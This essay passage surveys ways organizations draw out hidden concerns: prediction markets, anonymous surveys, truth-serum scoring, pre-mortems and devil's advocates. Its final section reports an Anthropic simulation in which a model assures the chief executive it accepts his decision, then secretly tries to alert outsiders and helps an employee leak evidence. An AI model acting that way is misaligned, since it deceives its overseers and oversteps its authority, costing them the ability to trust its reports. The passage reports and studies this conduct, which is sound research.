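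Many concerns would also make poor contracts. "The executive is dishonest" has no settlement date and no agreed judge. Questions about fraud are also hard to write, because someone must first suspect a particular kind of fraud. *Evaluating prediction markets for internal control applications* (Werner, 2016) concluded that companies should instead ask about a more general result and watch how the price moves in the meantime. An AI company could ask how many serious security incidents it will record by June. A sudden rise in the forecast would give managers a reason to investigate, even if nobody had written a question about the cause. The rise could also mean that traders expected better record-keeping.

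If an engineer bets that a disaster will happen and managers then investigate and prevent it, the engineer loses the bet because the warning worked. The company could cancel trades when it intervenes, but then the engineer would earn nothing for a useful warning. A fairer market would let employees bet on what an investigation can reveal, such as whether a review will find that a required test is missing.

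Finally, some traders could cause the event they bet on. Ottaviani and Sørensen's *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (2007) models this problem and its effect on prices. In the example, an engineer who has moved the contract from 2% to 10% would be about 170 points better off with a disaster than without one. An employee who has bet that a project will finish on time has a harmless reason to work harder, and nobody is likely to sabotage an AI model for a gift certificate. But such small prizes do little for an employee who fears losing a job for speaking up, and prizes large enough to outweigh that fear might also be large enough to tempt someone into sabotage.

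### Markets on scandals after FTX

After FTX collapsed, users of public forecasting sites, including the play-money site Manifold, set up markets on whether other prominent people would turn out to be involved in scandals. Outsiders could run these markets without a company's permission, so no manager could shut them down. A former colleague with doubts could trade under a false name without accusing anyone.

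These markets can be accurate without being useful. Suppose a site lists 100 well-known people, two of whom will be exposed as frauds within five years. If traders know nothing specific about any of them, they should price each person's contract at 2%. Those prices would be calibrated, but they would not help a charity decide whose money to accept. The prices become useful only if people with inside knowledge trade, and a play-money prize gives those people little reason to trade.

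They can also be unfair to the other 98 people. With the same formula and liquidity as before, a prankster who moves an innocent person's contract from 2% to 10% loses only 8.5 points, and that person has no stated accusation to rebut. Someone also has to define "scandal", and under a loose definition an embarrassing email would count the same as the theft of a billion dollars.

Larger public markets have not solved this. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* (2026), written by the creator of Google's current internal market, examined contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket, where people bet real money. It found 184 that could help judge whether governments and chief executives were telling the truth, with $173 million in trades. Two-thirds of that money was bet on contracts about the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and most of the other contracts were about President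 Trump. The article concludes that the markets are useful for monitoring known risks, but it found no evidence that they detect new ones. A story usually has to be big before enough people will trade on it, which is too late for an early warning.

The low outside forecast for FTX, between 1% and 2%, fits that pattern. It is good evidence that a crowd working mainly from public information can miss a danger. But one outcome can't prove that the crowd was badly calibrated, and the forecast doesn't show what employees would have predicted.

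An internal market at FTX might not have done much better. According to the trial testimony, only Bankman-Fried and three other executives knew about the fraud, and they would have had strong reasons to keep the price low. Other employees could have traded on the disorder they saw. That might have raised the price enough to justify an investigation, but Bankman-Fried would have decided whether to hold one.

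### Asking for a number

Instead of running a market, a company can ask employees for probabilities in an anonymous survey. Employees don't have to learn to trade, nobody sees one person's answer move a price, and people who have noticed nothing take part too. Surveys may also be about as accurate as markets. *Prediction Markets versus Alternative Methods*, a dissertation, compared markets with group meetings and with more structured methods such as Delphi, in which people give estimates and then revise them after seeing a summary of everyone's answers. In a laboratory experiment, the markets did about as well overall as the alternatives, but participants found the markets harder to use and were more likely to discount their results.

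If 98 employees put the chance of disaster at 2% and two put it at 60%, the average is about 3% and the median is 2%. Reporting only the average or the median would hide the two people the company most needs to hear from. The company should publish the full distribution of answers, at least where the group is large enough to keep the people with the highest estimates from being identified, and give those people a confidential way to explain their reasoning.

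Averaging also wastes separate evidence. The five employees with one clue each would all answer 9.5%, so their average is 9.5%, even though their clues together make trouble 63% likely. To recover that figure, an analyst has to measure how far each person has moved from the base rate. If the odds were O₀ before anyone noticed anything and the employees' own odds are O₁ to Oₙ, the pooled odds are

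O₀ × (O₁/O₀) × (O₂/O₀) × … × (Oₙ/O₀).

Here the starting odds, O₀, are 1 to 19, and each of the five employees' clues doubles them, which gives 32 to 19. This calculation is valid only if the clues are independent. An optional question about where each person's concern came from would help the analyst judge whether they are, though a detailed answer could identify the person who gave it.

Researchers at Hewlett-Packard tested another way to combine estimates in *Forecasting Uncertain Events with Small Groups* (Chen, Fine and Huberman, 2001). They first used a market to measure how willing each person was to take risks, then adjusted people's predictions for this and combined them with a formula other than a simple average. In their experiments, the combined forecast was far better than both the market's and the best participant's. This is encouraging for small safety teams, but the experimenters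 knew the true probabilities and what information they had given people, and nobody in a real company knows either.

An employee who thinks the danger is 10% but wants attention can write 50% on a survey without penalty, whereas in the market, betting at those odds would be a mistake. The company could reduce this problem by giving each person a secret code, asking about many events that will soon be settled, and keeping a Brier score for each code. People would then have a reason to protect the record of a code that nobody could trace to them, provided they believed it was untraceable.

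### Rewarding honesty when no answer will come

No later event can settle some questions, such as whether an employee trusts what an executive tells them about safety. In *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004), the psychologist Dražen Prelec proposed a way to reward honest answers to such questions. Each person answers the question and predicts how others will answer. Answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted score higher.

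For each answer, the main part of the score is

ln(share who gave it / share people predicted),

where the predicted share is a geometric mean of everyone's predictions. A second part rewards people for predicting the shares accurately.

The method works because people treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Suppose employees know that their company is equally likely to be healthy or troubled, and that 10% of employees distrust the executive if it is healthy and 40% if it is troubled. An employee who distrusts the executive should think it 80% likely that the company is troubled, and predict that 34% of colleagues share the distrust. An employee who trusts the executive should predict 22%. If the company is troubled, the combined prediction is 26%, but 40% say that they distrust the executive. The answer "distrust" is then more common than predicted, so it scores well.

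Employees don't know in advance which kind of company they work for, but if everyone else answers honestly, each can still expect to score highest by doing the same. An employee who distrusts the executive scores 0.17 on average for saying so and −0.12 for claiming trust. One who trusts the executive averages 0.02 for saying so and −0.33 for claiming distrust. The company can calculate the scores as soon as the survey closes, so it can reward employees without waiting for a disaster.

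Prelec's proof assumes a large group whose members start from the same beliefs and expect one another to answer honestly. If employees all expect one another to hide their distrust, the method no longer reliably rewards them for admitting it. The method also can't show whether an honest opinion is correct, since employees could sincerely distrust an honest executive because of a false rumour.

The reward is too small to overcome an employee's fear of losing their job. In the example, the distrustful employee gains about 0.3 points by being honest, or about $3 at $10 a point. The company would still need to pay each person the right amount while hiding who gave which answer. The method is better suited to people who would otherwise answer carelessly or say what they think the company wants to hear.

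The predictions may be worth collecting even without a reward. If 40% of employees distrust an executive but people predict 26%, many of those who distrust the executive are less alone than they think, like the hidden opponents in Kuran's model. Publishing both figures could make it easier for them to speak up, without exposing any individual.

### What is public about AI companies

Little is public about internal markets or probability surveys at frontier AI companies. The best-documented market is Google's current one, Gleangen, which started in 2020. By the time Google described it publicly, more than 10,000 employees had made over 175,000 predictions. Employees propose questions, moderators edit them, and traders bet play money to climb a leaderboard. *Mantic Monday* reported that employees mostly used it to predict when they would have to return to the office, and that those it spoke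 to saw no sign that executives paid it much attention. Most of the questions are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone at Google DeepMind has used the market to forecast a safety failure.

Anthropic has published the result of at least one small staff survey. Its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and risks, said that none of 16 employees surveyed thought the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The company used this result in deciding which safety rules applied to the model. But if 10% of all its researchers had disagreed, a random sample of 16 would have included none of them 19% of the time. Counting only the people who believe something also leaves out anyone who thinks there is a 10% chance of it. And the survey was about what a model could do, which is easier to discuss with an employer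 than whether a manager is ignoring a danger.

In spring 2026, a better question for OpenAI to ask everyone who tested its models would have been how likely an agent was to break out of a test environment by the end of the year. The two employees who reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring could have given a probability, and so could colleagues who had said nothing. The break-in at Hugging Face would have settled the question in July. Executives might have ignored a high forecast, just as they reportedly ignored the warnings, but the company would have had a dated record of how many people expected a breakout and how sure they were.

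## Experiments on pre-mortems and designated dissenters

Most organizations pool what their employees know by having them talk in meetings. In experiments since the 1980s, people in such meetings have mostly told one another things that everyone already knew. Pre-mortems and designated dissenters change the meeting's rules so that someone is more likely to voice a doubt that no one else has.

### Facts that only one person knows

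Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, illustrate the problem with three people choosing between A and B. Seven facts favor A and four favor B, all equally convincing. Everyone knows the four facts for B and one of the facts for A, and each person alone knows two of the other six. Each therefore sees three facts for A and four for B, and prefers B. Psychologists call this a hidden profile.

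A thorough discussion would reveal that A is better, because each person would learn four new facts for A and none for B. But people tend to recall and mention facts that support what they already prefer, and a fact that more people know has more chances to come up. If each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it, a fact that all three know has a 66% chance of coming up, compared with 30% for a fact that only one knows.

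Stasser and Titus had psychology students meet in groups of four to choose a student body president. The best candidate had eight good points and four bad ones, while the two rivals had four of each. In some groups, every student read all of these points. In the others, each student read all of the best candidate's bad points but only two of the good ones, though the group as a whole had all eight. The best candidate won in 83% of the fully informed groups and 18% of the others. The students' recall afterwards suggested that discussion had mostly preserved their distorted views of the candidates.

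Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 studies of this kind in a 2012 meta-analysis. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups in which everyone had all the information. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the difference. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* (2008), Lightle, Kagel and Arkes told people exactly how much each characteristic of a candidate was worth and paid them for choosing the best one. The groups still found that candidate less often than they would have by guessing.

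Longer discussion helps only if it brings out the right facts. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three to work out which of two professors a university had nominated for a teaching award. The quality of their decisions depended only on how much unshared information they discussed. Even when every relevant fact comes up, a group may still choose wrongly, because people judge new facts partly by whether they fit what they already prefer. Other experiments suggest that almost half of groups would fail for this reason alone.

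In the engineer's company, everyone knows that the security review finished and the contract was fine. Only the lawyer knows that nobody asked the legal department. A meeting about the executive would probably spend most of its time on the reassuring facts, even if nobody in the room was afraid.

### How a pre-mortem works

The psychologist Gary Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, describes the exercise as follows:

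1. The leader briefs the team on the plan, then announces that it has failed spectacularly.
2. For a few minutes, everyone separately writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, especially reasons they would normally be too diplomatic to mention.
3. Starting with the project manager, each person reads out one reason that nobody has given yet. They continue until the group has recorded all of them.
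4. The project manager later goes through the list looking for ways to strengthen the plan.

Several of these rules counter the habits that keep unshared facts hidden. People write before they talk, so the manager's opinion can't shape their lists. Nobody can repeat a reason a colleague has already given, so a fact that only one person knows becomes useful.

The exercise also makes raising problems helpful rather than disloyal. According to McKinsey Quarterly, teams are usually most harmonious at the start of a project, when bringing up problems can seem obstructive and disloyal. In a pre-mortem, the leader has already declared the plan a failure, so people can help only by explaining why it failed. *Joy Leads to Overconfidence, and a Simple Countermeasure* suggests that the method may work partly by "legitimizing doubts about the project."

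Many employees believe they shouldn't raise a problem without solid data or a solution. In a pre-mortem, they need only a plausible story. The exercise also gives them some deniability, as the random noise did for the garment workers, because colleagues can't tell which of someone's reasons are serious and which are filler.

One of Klein's examples involved software for planning military air campaigns. A team member who had said nothing in a long kickoff meeting pointed out in the pre-mortem that one algorithm wouldn't easily fit on some of the laptops in the field, so users would wait hours for results they needed quickly. The developers had already built a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. Klein invented the pre-mortem, so he is reporting the success of his own method, and nobody can know whether the problem would have come up without it.

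The method suits a concern about laptops better than one about a boss, because people read their own reasons aloud in front of the manager who will decide what to do about them. An engineer who wrote "the executive told the customer that an unfinished review was complete" would probably read out a different item. A company could collect unsigned lists and have an outsider read them out, though in a team of six the others might still guess who wrote what.

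### Thirty percent more of what?

Klein supports the method with 1989 research by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. He says they found that treating a future event as if it were past "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%," but they did not measure accuracy.

In *The premortem*, Collins compares Klein's sentence with the original research. Mitchell and colleagues found that people gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined it had certainly happened than when they considered that it might. The researchers didn't assess how good the reasons were.

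Suppose a team is asked what might go wrong and lists ten reasons, four of which are real dangers. A 30% increase would bring the list to thirteen. If the three extra reasons are as good as the others, about one of them is a real danger. If none of them is, the share of real dangers on the list falls from 40% to 31%.

Other papers repeat the stronger claim. *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) states it almost in Klein's words. *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, about helping a health center's patients to stop smoking, says that the technique improved the accuracy of identifying future outcomes by 30%, but that figure comes from counting explanations, not from testing forecasts. Klein and both papers rely on the same piece of evidence for the figure.

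### Effects on confidence and on plans

Later experiments have mostly measured confidence. *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence* (Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, 2010) compared ways of evaluating a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. According to Collins, 178 university students took part, and imagining that the plan had failed reduced their confidence in it about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence rose most among those who had done the pre-mortem.

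In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) found a similar drop in confidence among 53 students who judged a university's plan for handling a possible security breach. Students who imagined failure lost more confidence than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task. In a second experiment, with 43 students, the researchers expected groups to lose more confidence than individuals but found no clear difference, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest one. If people can do the exercise equally well alone, a company could collect pre-mortems privately, although someone would then have to combine them.

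Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before. Suppose a plan has a 60% chance of success and the team puts it at 80%. A pre-mortem that lowers the team's estimate to 60% corrects the error, but one that lowers it to 40% leaves the estimate just as far off. Neither experiment could show which had happened, because nobody carried out the plans.

*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021), a research poster, reports on 2,345 people who predicted basketball results, picked fantasy football players, pursued health goals or solved anagrams. Those who imagined doing badly became less confident, especially compared with people who imagined doing well. But they blamed more of their imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, and were no more likely to act to improve their results.

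The shift in blame is a problem for anyone who wants to hear about trouble inside an organization. A team at an AI company that imagined a disastrous release could list hackers, competitors and regulators without mentioning its own monitoring. The people in these studies were explaining personal failures, so a team might behave differently. The leader could require everyone to name at least one cause the company controls.

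The experiment most favorable to pre-mortems also had the most suitable participants. Gallop's *How to Catch a Black Swan* compared pre-mortems with brainstorming. According to Collins, 101 experienced program managers and engineers, in teams of four to six, spent 45 minutes looking for risks in a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. The plan came from a real project that had run into serious, unforeseen trouble. Expert judges scored the teams' work without knowing which method each team had used. The pre-mortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, proposed better changes to the plan, and more often identified the dangers that the real project had missed.

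This experiment comes closer than the others to measuring whether the reasons were right. But its 101 participants made up only about twenty teams, or ten for each method, and it used only one scenario. Unlike ordinary brainstorming, a standard pre-mortem also has people write alone first and take turns, so imagining failure may not account for all of the benefit. A manager who finds it too theatrical to announce an imagined failure might get much of the benefit by having people write before anyone speaks.

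There is less evidence on how plans turn out. When 52 army cadets worked in teams on timed field exercises, the teams that used pre-mortems committed fewer fouls than those that used a standard military review, and they needed no extra time. In *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023) followed ten teams near the start of a year-long game project. The teams found an average of 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 ways to prevent it. One of the main reasons was that their games were too complex. The teams could act on this warning themselves, but few simplified their games when they revised their plans.

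Organizations that regularly use pre-mortems tend to praise them. EFCOG, a group of contractors that run facilities for the US Department of Energy, reviewed 39 real pre-mortems from almost eight years at the Savannah River nuclear site and concluded that they had greatly improved the site's ability to identify risks. Miller, who led a team that reviewed US military concepts and strategies from 2002 to 2007, recalls that the team learned something new from a pre-mortem in each of a couple of dozen reviews. Learning something new is a weak test, and in both cases the people judging the method had chosen it.

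Miller and Rosenblum (2017) also note that in government, unlike among students, the results of a pre-mortem, or even the fact that someone held one, may leak to the press or Congress and undermine support for a strategy. They therefore ran theirs quietly, in a trusted group, and kept no written record. An AI company might do the same for fear of lawsuits. People can speak more freely without a record, but nobody can later check which warnings were right or show that managers had heard them.

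### Assigned and sincere dissent

In a pre-mortem, everyone spends half an hour doubting the plan, while a designated dissenter must doubt it throughout the discussion. In 1986 the management researchers Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared three ways for groups of business students to make strategic decisions. Some groups discussed the problem until they agreed. In others, half the members criticized the other half's plan (devil's advocacy). In the rest, half the members responded to the other half's plan with a rival one built on opposite assumptions (dialectical inquiry).

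Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry both led to better recommendations than seeking consensus did, and dialectical inquiry was best at exposing the assumptions behind a plan. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, more willing to keep working together and more inclined to accept the decision. Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of such experiments found that devil's advocacy worked better than relying on an expert's recommendation that nobody had criticized.

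Researchers have also tested devil's advocacy on hidden profiles. *Uncovering hidden profiles* reports that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but had more personal friction, which could make a decision harder to carry out. It recommends the technique only for teams that are already good at arguing constructively. It also warns that the benefit may be smaller when the hidden profile is stronger, which is when a group most needs help. In *Information sampling and group decision making*, Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues found that a procedure in which members acted as advocates led groups to discuss more of both shared and unshared information.

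In 2001 the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and two colleagues compared a person who sincerely disagreed with a group with three versions of a devil's advocate, which differed in what the group knew about the advocate's own opinion. The sincere dissenter led people to think of more and better solutions than any of the three advocates did. In related work, Nemeth found that facing a devil's advocate could lead people to think of more arguments for the view they already held.

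In an experiment published in 2006, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues asked 135 groups of three to choose among four job candidates, with the evidence for the best one split among the members (a "hidden profile"). Groups whose members all started out preferring the same wrong candidate hardly ever found the right one. Groups that started out disagreeing did better, even when no member preferred the right candidate. Real disagreement made the discussion more intense, which brought out more of the evidence. A dissenter can therefore help a group even when wrong, so someone who sees only a 10% chance of a problem can still be useful by raising it.

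### Why a role makes objections easy to dismiss

If the company makes the engineer its devil's advocate, objecting becomes the engineer's job, and the engineer might lose only 1 instead of 10 for an unfounded objection. Speaking up would then be worthwhile when the concern has more than about a 3% chance of being right, down from 25%, so a 10% chance would be easily enough.

But the listeners know that the engineer was assigned to object. Suppose that 5% of projects are in trouble, and that a certain colleague sincerely objects to 40% of the troubled ones and 10% of the rest. If that colleague objects, the chance that the project is in trouble rises to 17%. A devil's advocate objects to every project, so the objection itself leaves the chance at 5%, and only what the advocate says can change anyone's mind.

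Whether a devil's advocate believes an objection matters little if people can check it. If the objection is that the software won't run on the laptops, someone can try it. But some concerns are hard to justify, and the main evidence for them is that a sensible person who has watched closely is worried. Sincerity then matters a great deal, and a devil's advocate who has really stopped believing the executive has no obvious way to show that the doubt isn't part of the role.

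Leaders can also use the role to make a sincere critic harmless. James Thomson, who worked on Asia policy under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in 1968 that when the senior diplomat George Ball began to doubt the Vietnam War, colleagues encouraged him to become the in-house devil's advocate. In his account, the war continued while Ball could feel that he had done his duty and the others could feel that they had heard both sides.

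A company could learn more from a devil's advocate by letting them say which objections they believe. The advocate might argue against everything but press only two objections a year as personal beliefs, each with a probability. In a pre-mortem, too, nobody knows which of eighteen reasons for failure the people who wrote them take seriously. Afterwards, the leader could ask everyone to estimate privately how likely each reason is. A reason that most people put at 1% and two people put at 30% would be worth a confidential conversation.

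### Israel's devil's advocate unit

Israeli military intelligence has the best-known permanent devil's advocates. Egypt and Syria's attack in October 1973 surprised Israel despite many warning signs, because senior analysts were convinced that Egypt would not yet go to war. Military intelligence then set up a small unit to argue against its analysts' assessments.

Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the directorate's research division, described the unit in a 2007 paper for the Brookings Institution. The unit criticized the analysts' reports, wrote papers arguing the opposite, and examined disastrous possibilities that the defense establishment thought unlikely. Its staff were experienced officers whom the analysts respected, and its memos went straight to the head of military intelligence and the main decision makers. Analysts of any rank could separately write memos disagreeing with the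 official view, so the system allowed sincere dissent as well as assigned dissent.

Before Hamas attacked Israel from Gaza on October 7, 2023, killing about 1,200 people, the prevailing view was that Hamas didn't want a major war. According to Israeli press reports, the head of the devil's advocate unit had warned several times in the weeks before the attack that Hamas might soon start a confrontation. If the reports are right, the unit did its job and the warning reached people who could act.

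However, a warning of a confrontation is much less specific than a warning of an invasion, and its readers had reason to discount it. Suppose such a unit challenges the prevailing view once a month, and this view proves disastrously wrong once in ten years. Then 119 of its 120 challenges are not followed by a disaster, and commanders who react strongly to each one will soon stop doing so. To know whether the autumn warnings deserved more attention than usual, someone would have to compare them with what the unit had written in quieter years.

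Sincere dissent didn't succeed either. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Israel had obtained a Hamas plan for an attack like that of October 7 more than a year before it happened. In July 2023 an analyst in the signals intelligence unit warned that a Hamas training exercise closely matched the plan. A colonel praised the analyst's work but considered the scenario imaginary. Unlike the devil's advocates, this analyst had specific evidence and plainly believed the warning. The analyst's warning and those of the devil's advocates, like the warnings about FTX, are well known only because a disaster followed.

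### Students and people with careers

Almost all the controlled experiments used students or other volunteers who could speak up without risking their careers. Even so, participants in the hidden-profile studies failed to mention many facts about the candidates. Employees have the same difficulty sharing information and are often afraid as well, so in this respect the experiments probably understate the problem.

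In other respects, hidden-profile experiments exaggerate the problem. The researchers divide the evidence so that every group member starts out misled, and nobody knows how often that happens in real organizations. Employees can also bring notes, find out who knows what, and return to a subject the following week. So the finding that groups with a hidden profile are eight times less likely to choose well doesn't mean companies miss seven out of eight warnings.

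The mismatch is more serious for pre-mortems. Klein's main claim is that the exercise makes it safe for knowledgeable people with worries to speak up, but students who first saw a plan ten minutes ago have no worries they are holding back and no boss they might offend. These experiments can show that imagining failure helps people think of reasons a plan might fail, but not that it helps them voice reasons they already had. The torpedo study used experienced professionals, but not on their own project.

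Playing devil's advocate is also easier in a laboratory than at work. Participants argue for an hour with people they may never see again, while employees have to work with the same colleagues the next day. At work, the extra friction that researchers measured could turn into the gradual exclusion that employees told interviewers they feared.

A better experiment would use real projects. Before a planning meeting, an outsider would privately ask each team member what worried them and how likely it was to happen. A random half of the teams would then hold a pre-mortem and the rest an ordinary review. The outsider could count how many of the private worries came up in each kind of meeting, and record whether the plans changed and, a year later, which worries had been right. Forty teams of six, with two worries per person, would provide 480 worries. That would be enough to learn whether a pre-mortem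 gets frightened people to talk, but not enough to judge forecasts of rare disasters.

### Language models as dissenters

A language model has no career to protect, so it could play devil's advocate without the usual reluctance. Chiang, Lu and colleagues tested this in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024), with groups that made decisions using recommendations from another AI system. In some groups, a language model argued against the recommendation, and in others it argued against the majority's view. The researchers found some evidence that arguing against the recommendation helped groups better judge when to rely on it. Adding the model usually didn't make the task feel like much more work.

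Today's far more capable models would probably argue better than those of 2024, but people know that a model will argue for any side on request, so its objections are as easy to dismiss as those of a person playing the role. To supply information that an employee is withholding, a model would also need access to employees' messages and files, beyond what the group has already read.

In July 2026 Anthropic published a simulation of an AI system with that kind of access. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘This is AI out of control’* (2026) revealed that the simulated chief executive was a fictional version of Anthropic's own, Dario Amodei. The researchers named the company's Claude Opus 4.5 model "Atlas" and placed it in an invented Anthropic safety team, where it could read employees' calendars, messages and research documents. The researchers told it to be honest and helpful, and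 to do what was right even if that was difficult.

The researchers led Atlas to discover conflicting results in a safety test of a model that the company was about to release. Atlas raised the matter with the team and then emailed the simulated Amodei, who replied that he had reviewed the evidence and decided to proceed. Atlas answered, "I respect that the call is yours to make." It then tried to alert outside researchers. When that failed, it gave the evidence to a junior employee named Jenny, encouraged her to take the concern outside the company, and helped her leak it.

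Up to the email, Atlas did what a company might want from a designated dissenter. It noticed a discrepancy, told the people responsible and made sure that the person in charge had seen the evidence. But then it told the chief executive that it accepted the decision, and afterwards worked against it. An executive who learned of this would have good reason to stop believing what Atlas said, including its next safety warning.

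Anthropic called the behavior clearly misaligned. Aengus Lynch, the lead researcher, told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism it was "clearly an example of AI out of control" even if the motives were ethical, because nobody could be sure an AI would always act on ethical motives. He also asked who would be accountable. Nobody had told Atlas to leak anything or coach anyone, and much of Jenny's motivation to act came from Atlas, so it would be hard to hold her fully responsible.

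Maury Shenk, who runs an AI alignment company, objected to drawing conclusions about real workplaces from the simulation. Shenk said that researchers can design such scenarios to produce a particular outcome, and that Anthropic seems to have an incentive to present language models as very dangerous. The first point is fair, because the scenario supplied an apparent cover-up and an instruction to do the right thing. The simulation shows that a model can behave this way, but it doesn't show how often a model would do so.

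Even rare mistakes would add up in a system that reads everything. If an assistant came across 5,000 ambiguous test results a year and wrongly saw a cover-up in one out of every thousand, it would make five false accusations a year. Copies of the same model at different companies would tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement would add little evidence. Employees who knew that an assistant was reading their messages for signs of wrongdoing might also write less down, leaving both the assistant and human investigators with less evidence.

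A company could limit an AI system to sending warnings to a short list of people, including a board member or outside evaluator who doesn't report to the chief executive. That would be safer than letting the system choose its own recipients, but the people on the list would still have to read the warning and decide whether to act.
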